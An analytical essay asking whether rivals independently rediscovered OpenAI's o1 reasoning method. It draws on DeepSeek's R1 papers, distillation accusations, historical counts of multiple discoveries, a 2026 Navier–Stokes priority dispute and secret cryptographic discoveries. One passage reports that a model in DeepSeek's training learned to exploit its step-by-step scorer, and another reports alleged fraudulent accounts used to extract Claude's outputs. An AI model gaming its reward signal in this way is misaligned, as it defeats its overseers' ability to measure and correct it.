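In late January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had "independently found" some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement deserves some weight because it conceded something to a competitor. But Chen was judging from DeepSeek's paper, which describes the method but not when the company thought of it. He could tell that DeepSeek had worked out for itself things that OpenAI had kept secret, but not whether it would have looked for them without o1. DeepSeek's researchers knew by January that OpenAI had succeeded, so R1 wasn't an independent discovery in the strict sense.

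DeepSeek's failures support Chen's reading. Its researchers tried using a separate model to score every step of the reasoning, an approach OpenAI had explored in a 2023 paper. They found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model they were training learned to exploit the scorer. They also tried tree search, inspired by DeepMind's Go-playing programs, but there were too many possible continuations. They ended up mainly rewarding correct answers. Moonshot, which published Kimi k1.5 on the same day DeepSeek published R1, also used neither step-by-step scoring nor tree search.

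Many outsiders expected o1 to rely on those techniques, so both companies reached their methods by ignoring or rejecting the popular guesses. They may still have had a hint from the Sequoia Capital interview soon after the launch. Brown said there that OpenAI's team had long discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and backtrack. The team then let the model think for longer, as a baseline, and these abilities emerged by themselves. He called the approach clean and scalable. A researcher stuck on tree search could have learned a good deal about the method from that remark.

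Around the time of Chen's post, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Both his accusation and Chen's statement could be true, since a company can develop a training method on its own and also train on a rival's outputs.

More specific accusations followed a year later, but they concerned later models. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to extract outputs. The purpose was to train the next generation of R1, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Distilled US Models To Gain an Edge*, which quotes Bloomberg. Just Security, a law and policy site, reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using more than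 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had no reasoning model on the market until February 2025, so Claude can't have supplied R1 with long reasoning of the kind o1 produced. The later accusations make it more believable that DeepSeek was willing to copy in 2024, but they don't show that it did.

In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) went further, saying that DeepSeek had created R1 through distillation. He cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve the model, but such data can come from many sources besides a rival's model.

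DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reports. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. That evidence suggests that copying was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that it didn't happen. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data.

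In the supplement, DeepSeek's researchers concede that the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have picked up knowledge from OpenAI's models indirectly. They say that they trained it only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding OpenAI outputs in the final phase of pre-training. Most of the AI-written text on the web at the time must have come from models older than o1, and o1's raw reasoning was hidden, so DeepSeek's model probably learned little of what made o1 new this way.

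DeepSeek's best evidence against copying is R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of how to reason. It solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model built on the same base and 79.8% for the finished R1, which also learned from worked examples. If R1 was trained directly on OpenAI's outputs, they were most likely among those worked examples, which can have added only about two percentage points on this exam.

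Copying would still have been tempting, because distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, was cheaper and worked better than reinforcement learning for a small developer. In another experiment, DeepSeek's researchers tried each method on a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. The model scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 73% after training on R1's outputs.

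### A control that tests only one explanation

The supplement describes a further experiment, probably also because the referees asked about copying. A model trained on web text from after September 2024 might have learned from examples of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek's researchers therefore used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. They trained it with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates and tested it on the AIME.

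| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, as refined by Alibaba | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The score on the 2024 exam nearly tripled, to 22.3%, although the model's training data before DeepSeek trained it can't have included any text from o1. That data could have included text from older OpenAI models, and 22.3% is far below R1's score. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach some reasoning without anything copied from o1, but it doesn't show how R1 itself got so good.

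The date of the experiment matters even more here than its result, but the supplement's wording leaves the date ambiguous. It could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before OpenAI launched o1, or only that Alibaba released the base model before then. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before the launch, it would already have had a small reasoning model working, and the argument that it was already close would be very strong.

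The second reading is more likely. According to the supplement, DeepSeek chose this model to make sure it hadn't been trained on reasoning like o1's. Nobody could have chosen a model for that reason in August 2024, because o1 wasn't public yet. DeepSeek's first attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model also failed, which would be odd if an early experiment on a model of the same size had gone so well (although Alibaba's model specialised in mathematics and DeepSeek's may not have). The second test can't have taken place before February 2025, when students first sat the 2025 exam.

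If the experiment came after o1, it can't measure the demonstration effect. Although the model had no information about o1, the researchers knew from it that rewarding right answers could lead to long and useful reasoning. That gave them a reason to continue for 10,000 updates even if the first thousand were disappointing.

That knowledge could have mattered most after a failure. Suppose a team gives the approach a 50% chance of working and thinks that, even if it works, each attempt has a 60% chance of failing. After one failure, Bayes' rule lowers the team's belief in the approach to 38%, and after two failures to 26%. Many teams would stop there. A team that has just seen o1's results knows that the approach works, so it blames its own set-up and tries a bigger model.

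At some point, DeepSeek moved from small models that failed to large ones that succeeded. If the failures came in the summer of 2024 and the change in the autumn, o1 may have rescued the project. If both came before o1's release in September, DeepSeek was already making good progress without it. The supplement says only that the failures came in the initial phase of development, so the date that would most help settle the question is missing. Rae thought that many people elsewhere had probably tried and failed too, because so many details have to be right at once.

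### Leaks before the launch

Even the date of the demonstration is uncertain, because news of OpenAI's project had been leaking for ten months. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman, press reports described an internal project called Q*. According to a report quoted in Interconnects, Q* could solve certain mathematical problems given enough computing power. Further rumours followed in the summer of 2024 about a project called Strawberry, which became o1.

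Counting from November 2023 changes what the earlier records can show:

| Evidence of earlier work | Before the launch of o1? | Before the Q* leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's research on chains of thought, 2022 | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek's GRPO, February 2024 | yes | no |
| Google's reinforcement learning for "at least a year" | yes | possibly |
| AlphaProof, July 2024 | yes | results no, project probably |
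| DeepMind's paper on test-time compute, August 2024 | yes | no |

Rae was speaking in spring 2025, so "at least a year" means Google's work began by spring 2024, possibly after the leak. GRPO was published less than three months after the leak, in a paper that also involved collecting a huge set of mathematical web pages and pre-training a model on them. Most of that project must have been under way before the leak, but the reinforcement learning work came last and could have been added afterwards. Yang's remark to KrASIA that Moonshot had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on" gives no date.

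However, the leaked reports claimed only that OpenAI had something that could do maths, with no scores, charts or model that a sceptic could try. Lambert based his first guess about o1 on his earlier theory of Q*, which involved searching through possible steps and scoring each one. If rivals made the same guess, the leaks may have sent some of them towards tree search, which DeepSeek tried without success. The leaks could therefore have raised interest in the problem while delaying its solution.

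Some apparent leaks are also coincidences. In 2024, people online enjoyed asking chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which the chatbots often got wrong. The o1 team feared that someone had leaked the project's name, Strawberry, but as far as Brown knew, nobody had.

Private conversation is harder to trace than press reports. Labenz asked Rae about the theory that researchers share their work over drinks at parties in San Francisco. Rae replied that researchers had converged on promising ideas long before such parties existed, but he didn't say whether any information had spread that way. Gossip would have reached Californian companies more easily than Chinese ones, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek showed their models a month before Google did. That counts a little against gossip as the main explanation, although Google is generally slow to release products and may have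 had a working model in October.

The Q* leaks also affect how much OpenAI could have slowed its rivals by not announcing o1. If the leaks set rivals to work in November 2023, then OpenAI's success sped them up by more than the dates after September 2024 suggest, but its announcement sped them up by less. A company has much less control over what its employees say than over what it announces, and OpenAI's employees talked about Q* almost a year before the company announced o1.

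## Counts of discoveries made more than once

The records on o1 don't establish whether Google and DeepSeek were already on course to build reasoning models. With so little evidence on this case, it helps to know how often rivals are close in general. Researchers have tried to estimate this by counting discoveries made more than once. Their figures imply that rivals are close in anywhere from about one project in twenty to more than half. Much of the difference comes from how long they give a rival to make the same discovery.

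### Lists of multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives some standard examples, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications at almost the same time.

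The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 multiples, or discoveries made independently more than once. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries with only one discoverer need explaining. One possible reason is that others heard the news and stopped before they had finished. A list of multiples omits these people, although they are the rivals who were already close.

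Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. A list of successes therefore can't show how likely any one rival was to succeed.

The number of multiples also depends on how broadly one describes a discovery. Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin all have a claim to the light bulb, but they built different lamps. Similarly, more companies matched o1 if any reasoning model counts than if the model had to equal the full o1's exam score.

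### What chance alone would produce

In *Independent Discovery in Science and Technology* (1978), the psychologist Dean Simonton examined whether luck could explain the pattern of multiples. Imagine that many researchers could find each idea, that each has only a small chance of doing so, and that nobody's success affects anybody else's. The number of discoverers per idea then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If ideas have μ discoverers on average, the probability that an idea has exactly k is

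P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. With an average of one discoverer per idea, P(0) and P(1) both equal e^(−1), or about 37%. Researchers therefore miss about 37% of the ideas, find another 37% once, and find the remaining 26% more than once.

The multiples provide a partial test of the model, even though nobody can list the ideas that researchers missed. The table compares Merton's 264 cases with the proportions the model predicts.

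| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | Poisson model, average of one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model fits the counts well up to four discoverers. Simonton took this kind of fit as evidence that chance plays a large part in discovery. If he was right, discoveries are less inevitable than Merton thought, because researchers miss more than a third of the ideas within their reach.

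However, the average of one is uncertain. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs is a third of the average, so Merton's 51 triples and 179 pairs give an average of 0.85. Discoveries with three claimants are probably more famous than those with two, so historians may have missed more of the pairs. If they missed half of the pairs and none of the triples, the true average would be only 0.43.

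In Simonton's model, one laboratory's success doesn't change anyone else's chances, so once a laboratory has succeeded, the probability that no one else does is e^(−μ).

| Average discoverers per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Chance that a given discoverer has company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 86% |

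The table also illustrates Merton's defence of duplicated research. He warned that funders who pay only one team per problem may get no discovery. In the model, halving the average number of discoveries per idea from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of ideas that nobody finds from 37% to 61%.

In *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* (1983), Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the assumption that discoverers don't affect one another. They argued for a model in which each discovery makes a repeat of it less likely, because the news spreads and other researchers move on. Suppose three teams are on course to make the same discovery in months 1, 5 and 9. If news takes a year to travel, historians will count three discoverers. If it takes three months and the other teams then stop, they will count one. The same three teams were working on the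 problem in both cases, so the count depends partly on how fast news travels.

Their effect can't fully explain the counts, because it would make discoveries with many discoverers rarer than the Poisson model predicts, but they are more common. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found this excess in Merton's list, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, and in two newer datasets. A simple explanation is that some ideas attract far more researchers than others.

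Suppose half of all ideas are popular, with an average of 1.8 discoverers, and half are obscure, with an average of 0.2. Researchers would find 28% of ideas more than once, almost the same as in Simonton's case. But if someone discovers a popular idea, the chance that someone else also discovers it would be 83%, compared with 18% for an obscure one. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to a particular AI breakthrough. Reasoning models were surely a popular idea by 2024, so the chance that OpenAI was not their only discoverer was probably well above average.

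### Parallel projects in a confidential database

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found a way to detect parallel projects that published papers would not reveal. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals and firing X-rays at them. Two teams studying the same protein are looking for the same answer, generally by the same method, which makes it much easier to tell whether they have made the same discovery.

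Journals require these teams to upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database records the upload date but keeps the upload secret until it releases the structure, usually two to six months later, at about the time of publication. If a team never publishes, the database releases the structure after a year. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's became public. The second team therefore couldn't have copied the structure from the database, though it could have heard a rumour. But 80% of the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication.

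In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University studied the same pair of linked proteins.

| Event | Irvine | Leiden |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
| Uploaded the structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |

Leiden collected its data seven months before Irvine, uploaded its structure a week after Irvine, and released it 63 days after Irvine's release. But Irvine's release can't have saved Leiden any time in solving the structure, because Leiden had finished 11 weeks before that release. The upload dates show how far the rival had got when it saw the demonstration, a record that is missing for GPT-3 and o1.

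Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. The 67,297 include many projects on proteins whose structures were already known, so races were probably more common among projects that could still have come first. The 5% also covers only rivals who had finished within a few months of each other. If finishing dates are evenly spread and the typical secret period is four months, about 15% of projects would have had a rival finish within a year of them.

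Being beaten to publication harmed researchers less than they feared. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to guess how much it would harm them and compared the guesses with records of actual cases.

| | Researchers' average guess | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being beaten between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
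| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Papers that came second received about four-fifths as many citations as those that came first. Citations to later work fell by 34% for early-career scientists who came second, compared with 16% for veterans.

The biologists overestimated the risk ninefold, which is a reason to be careful with insiders' testimony. An insider who says that rivals were about to publish may be reporting a sincere fear rather than knowledge. Some of the biologists may have been imagining unusually important projects, which attract more competition, but their guesses were still too pessimistic when Hill and Stein compared them with the most similar cases in the database.

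They also looked at teams that had collected data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer between collecting data and uploading a structure than teams that had already uploaded when they were beaten. They tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's structure to help solve their own. In this field, a rival's success may therefore have delayed the losers' next result even while making part of the work easier. But the comparison exaggerates the delay, because a slow team is more likely to be overtaken before it uploads.

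AI companies have no such database. The closest equivalents are scattered details that companies choose to disclose, such as the training dates in DeepMind's paper on Gopher.

### Counting with citations

For other fields, researchers have tried to detect multiples automatically from the way later papers cite earlier ones. Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on:

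D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores close to 1 when nearly all later papers cite it but not its references. Li and colleagues took 12,564 well-cited papers from 1900 to 2020 with scores above 0.2 and grouped those that shared the same most-cited reference. They treated each group as a pool of multiples because its papers had displaced the same predecessor. They concluded that breakthroughs generally come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

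But papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. One of their examples is the structure of DNA, where a paper by James Watson and Francis Crick and another by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling displaced a mistaken model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin and Gosling's work before he and Crick built their model. The two papers may show that someone would soon have found the double helix, but not that two teams found it independently.

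The disruption index also tends to miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, describe the discovery of the J/ψ meson, a particle that teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced on the same day in November 1974. Their papers appeared in the same issue of a journal and cited each other, so anyone who later cited both seemed to be citing a paper and its predecessor. The mutual citations reduced one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64, far below the cutoff that Li and colleagues used.

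Kim and colleagues instead gave each paper a list of numbers, called its future vector, that represents how later papers use it. A program learned these vectors by following chains of citations, so two papers have similar vectors if later research uses them in similar ways. Among 332,518 physics papers, the method found 18,417 pairs from the same year with the closest vectors. They then checked the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. They judged 34 to be independent discoveries. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding across several papers, and the remaining 16 were neither.

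They classed a paper as independent if its authors acknowledged the parallel work, for instance by saying they had recently become aware of it. But authors have a reason to present their work as independent, and "recently" could mean after they finished or halfway through. The 34 papers also come from a group selected for looking like multiples, so they don't show how common multiples are in physics.

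Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied this method to AI using 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Of these, 22,302 had enough citation data to compare. Huang started with pairs of papers from the same year that had very similar future vectors, then narrowed them down.

| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
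| Same year and similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No shared authors | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both papers on the same topic | 4 |

The third step removed nearly all the pairs, because the method is unreliable for papers with few citations. One of the two closest pairs matched a paper on representing networks with one on least-squares regression. The 162 remaining pairs are also doubtful as multiples, since 158 of them join papers on different topics. Huang confirmed one same-topic pair, two papers about robots handling objects, but judging by their titles, they don't look like the same discovery. One concerns the measurements a robot needs to fit things together, and the other is a benchmark for safe handling.

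Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggested that one reason is the speed of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Suppose two teams are going to finish the same work, one in March and the other in April. If both submit to journals that take months to publish, neither sees the other's paper in time, and the pair will count as a multiple. If the first team posts a preprint in March, the second will read it, cite it and probably present its own work as an improvement. The parallel discovery then looks like one paper building on another, which is Brannigan and Wanner's objection applied to a field where news travels almost instantly.

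By Hill and Stein's figures, 5% of projects are in a race when the secret period is four months. If that period were four days and the teams finished on the same dates, only about a thirtieth as many projects would be in a race, or less than 0.2%, although just as many teams would be working in parallel.

Huang didn't test this explanation against others. ICLR's nine years span three to five generations of research topics, which may give similar papers time to become recognized as predecessor and successor. AI papers may also resemble each other because they aim at the same benchmark, which would make them shared responses to earlier work rather than independent discoveries. The comparison with physics is also uneven, because Kim and colleagues checked papers with more than 300 citations and Huang required only three.

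In one check, Huang counted a pair as independent only if neither paper cited the other. The J/ψ papers would fail that test, and so would the Leiden paper, which mentioned Irvine's result because it came out while the Leiden paper was under review. AI papers cite new work quickly, so this rule would exclude many real multiples in AI.

A low count of AI discoveries made more than once is weak evidence that rivals are rarely close. News travels fast, so a rival that was nearly finished may hear of the first result before publishing its own, and then be counted as a follower with a short lag, like those after o1. A count based on public dates would list Moonshot as a follower no matter what it had been doing before o1's release in September 2024.

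### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Independence can be hard to establish even when the people involved are known and can speak for themselves. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the speed of a fluid can become infinite under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

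The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been doing unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of this work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

These statements don't quite contradict each other, because someone can hear about a method without seeing the work. If OpenAI's staff heard nothing, the discovery could be independent. If they heard only that Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a solution, the rumour could have had a demonstration effect. If they also heard which method the pair were using, they learned part of the solution, which is more than a demonstration effect.

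The minimum build time test is no help here. If the agents needed only 88 hours, a hint that reached OpenAI a week before the announcement could have been early enough. (The 88 hours may not include the time people spent preparing the agents.)

On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force. This is a stronger result, since zero force is a special case of a smooth force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had heavy assistance from AI, and both proofs have computer-checkable versions, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

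The November proofs make it more believable that Buckmaster and Alpöge already had a powerful method in September, but don't show how much of it the pair had then. By November they could also have studied OpenAI's proof for ten weeks, so the same doubt about independence applies. The computer checks can establish that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from.

Dated drafts, saved file versions and messages between Buckmaster and Alpöge could show which method they had and when. OpenAI's most useful records would be the instructions to the agents and the logs of the 88-hour run. If a person told the agents to use the disputed method, investigators would need to find out where that person got it. If the agents arrived at it after trying several others, OpenAI's account would look much stronger. Training records could show whether the model had learned from Buckmaster's prompts,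 and access logs could show whether any employee had read them.

Staff messages would still matter, because OpenAI might have chosen the problem after hearing that someone else was about to solve it. OpenAI holds most of these records, so an outside examiner would need its cooperation.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier work would make this a case of parallel effort even if OpenAI had heard about that work. Without the missing records, we can't tell whether it was also an independent discovery. Historians compiling lists like Merton's rarely had anything like an agent's log, so some of the discoveries they counted as independent may have been influenced by conversations that nobody wrote down.

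### From a count to a probability

The counts are most useful as a prior probability, a starting estimate of how likely it is that a rival was already working on a result. Evidence about the particular case can then raise or lower that estimate. For example, suppose a match appears within three months of a demonstration, and that this would happen 60% of the time if a rival already had a project under way and 15% of the time if none did. Bayes' rule combines these percentages with the prior to give the updated probability.

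| Prior probability of a parallel project | Probability after a match within three months |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the protein races | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 63%, as in the Poisson model with an average of one | 87% |

After the same quick match, a parallel project is still unlikely under the first prior but very likely under the last. For a popular idea that several well-funded AI companies could pursue, 5% is almost certainly too low, because it counts only rivals who had already finished, in a field with thousands of possible proteins to study. The 63% figure depends on a historical average rather than data on AI, and that average might be half as large. It also sets no limit on how long the other discoverer might take.

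Even if we were certain that a rival had a parallel project, we wouldn't know how many months the demonstration saved. That depends on how much work the rival had left and how quickly it would have done it. Counts of multiples leave out both, though the time others took to repeat secret discoveries can partly reveal them. A count of parallel projects would include Leiden, which had already finished when Irvine's structure became public, as well as a team that had only just collected its data and might still have had a year or two of work ahead.

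## Secret discoveries and how long others took to repeat them

If the first person to discover something tells nobody, anyone who discovers it later does so without a demonstration that it can be done. We can therefore observe, rather than estimate, when the later team would succeed without an announcement. An announcement could have saved that team at most the time between the two discoveries, and the team would still have had to do the work after hearing the news.

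AI companies haven't kept discoveries secret for long enough to show much about how long others take to repeat them. OpenAI held GPT-3 back for about four months and DeepMind held Gopher back for about nine, while cryptographers have kept discoveries secret for decades.

### Public-key cryptography

Two people exchanging coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, the receiver instead publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a different key that decrypts it. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out this method at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates the agency's official disclosure to 1997.

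Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought encryption without a key shared in advance was obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind when he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It described a scheme in which the receiver of a phone call adds noise to the line to mask the speech, then subtracts the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it showed that a receiver who takes part in the encryption needs no key in advance. Once Ellis asked whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, he proved in a few minutes that it could in theory. So the secret discovery itself began with a demonstration effect, from a 25-year-old report of a scheme nobody had used.

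Ellis set out the proof in a secret report in January 1970, but had no practical method. For almost four years, his colleagues knew that one was possible in theory but still worried that they were trying to break some subtle law of mathematics. Cocks (1973) described a practical method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. If P is 3 and Q is 11, N is 33. To send the number 2, the sender computes 2³³ and divides by 33, which leaves 8. The receiver uses the primes to work out the power 17, then raises 8 to that power and divides by 33, which leaves 2. An eavesdropper would have to find P and Q from N, which was hopeless, as far as anyone knew, if N was large enough.

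This is essentially RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described at MIT in 1977. RSA lets the receiver choose the power instead of always using N, a difference Ellis calls superficial.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | May 1975 (Diffie) | 64 |
| RSA | 20 November 1973 (Cocks) | 4 April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 40 |
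| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 10 August 1976 (Williamson) | May 1976 (Hellman) | none on paper |

The public dates for the first and last rows come from *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988). Whitfield Diffie had the general idea of public-key cryptography in May 1975, and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman found the key exchange a year later. One side picks a secret number a, and the other picks a secret number b. Using a public number x, they send each other the remainders of xᵃ and xᵇ after division by a large prime. Both can then compute the remainder of xᵃᵇ and use it as a key, but an eavesdropper can't easily do so.

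The dated papers don't prove that Williamson found the exchange first, though accounts of the GCHQ work often credit him with it. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a clumsier method in which the message crosses the line three times. The simple exchange appears in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), written two months after Diffie and Hellman gave a conference talk in New York for which they had prepared the same idea. Williamson doesn't mention them, and Ellis says that Williamson thought of the method long before writing it down. But Williamson does cite a journal article from June 1976, so he was following open research. Because he could have learned of the idea from public work, this case can't show how long others took to repeat a secret discovery.

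RSA gives a cleaner figure and a rough idea of how much time an announcement would have saved. In December 1975 Diffie and Hellman circulated a paper that proposed public-key encryption but gave no practical way to do it. RSA followed about 16 months later. If an announcement by GCHQ in November 1973 had set off work at the same pace, RSA would have appeared in March 1975, two years earlier. That estimate is probably too high, because a bare announcement would have explained less than the paper did. GCHQ also couldn't have promised that the method was secure. By August 1976 Williamson had no proof of its security and had "come to doubt the whole theory".

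### Checking for leaks

These waits measure independent discovery only if no hint of the secret got out. Diffie had been thinking about secure telephone calls since 1965, when a friend told him that the US National Security Agency (NSA) encrypted the calls inside its own building. Diffie says in *Finding New Directions in Cryptography*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the friend was wrong. In 1974 an IBM researcher told Diffie that he couldn't say much because of a secrecy order, but suggested that Diffie look up Hellman.

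Hellman describes being influenced by DES, a standard cipher that the US government proposed in March 1975 without explaining its design. He suspected that the NSA wanted ciphers it could break and others couldn't, which made him think about trap doors, hidden shortcuts that work only for those who know them. From there, he says, it was a small step to public-key cryptography. So secretive agencies did influence the public discovery, but none of these episodes revealed that someone had already made it. In the early 1980s, remarks by the NSA's director first alerted Diffie to an earlier secret discovery, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

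The strongest evidence against a leak is that Merkle had the idea without knowing Diffie or Hellman. In autumn 1974, as an undergraduate at Berkeley, he proposed a project on it for a computer security course. His teacher rejected the proposal, and he dropped the course but kept working on the idea. The first method in his *C.S. 244 Project Proposal* was for both sides to guess keywords until they happened to pick the same one. Someone working from a leak would probably not have started there. If Merkle's proposal counts as the same discovery, the time others took to repeat Ellis's discovery falls from 64 months to about 57.

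The NSA may have discovered public-key cryptography even earlier, but Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, says it remains unclear whether it did so before hearing of the idea from others. He adds that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which let a receiver check who sent a message. Diffie reached his idea through signatures, so an announcement from GCHQ wouldn't have given him everything he found.

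### Sixteen years for a method of attack

The cipher that made Hellman suspicious concealed a different discovery, a method of attacking ciphers called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and records how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that turn up more often than chance would predict reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA) presented the method in August 1990.

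In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, disclosed that his team at IBM had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the cipher to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers. Public researchers took about 16 years to rediscover the attack, compared with just over three years for RSA.

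Unlike GCHQ, IBM had published a clue. DES scrambles messages with fixed tables of numbers, which anyone could study from 1975. Biham and Shamir found that DES resisted their attack surprisingly well and that small changes to the tables made it much weaker. But only someone who already knew the attack could see what that pattern meant. The designers had made the cipher stronger, but many of the researchers who suspected for years that the tables hid something were looking for a trap door.

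Neither wait is typical of secrets in general, because in both cases outsiders repeated the discovery and the original discoverers later disclosed theirs. According to Ellis, agencies normally reveal such a secret only when they have nothing more to gain from keeping it, which often means after someone else has published it. Secrets that nobody has repeated are missing from the sample. If outsiders took 20 years on average to repeat a secret discovery, but historians learned only of those repeated within ten years, the average recorded wait would be 4.6 years.

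### How often people find the same software flaw

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else finds a software flaw that its first discoverer has not made public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used data on more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group that had kept them secret. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including Chrome, Firefox and Android, and found that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

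The studies' results differ partly because they drew on different data. RAND could detect a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so it missed any other group that found the same flaw and kept it secret. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers, so their sample consists of flaws that people could find and wanted to report. Those flaws also come from popular programs that many people search with similar tools, whereas a group that sells or uses exploits has good reason to prefer flaws that others will overlook.

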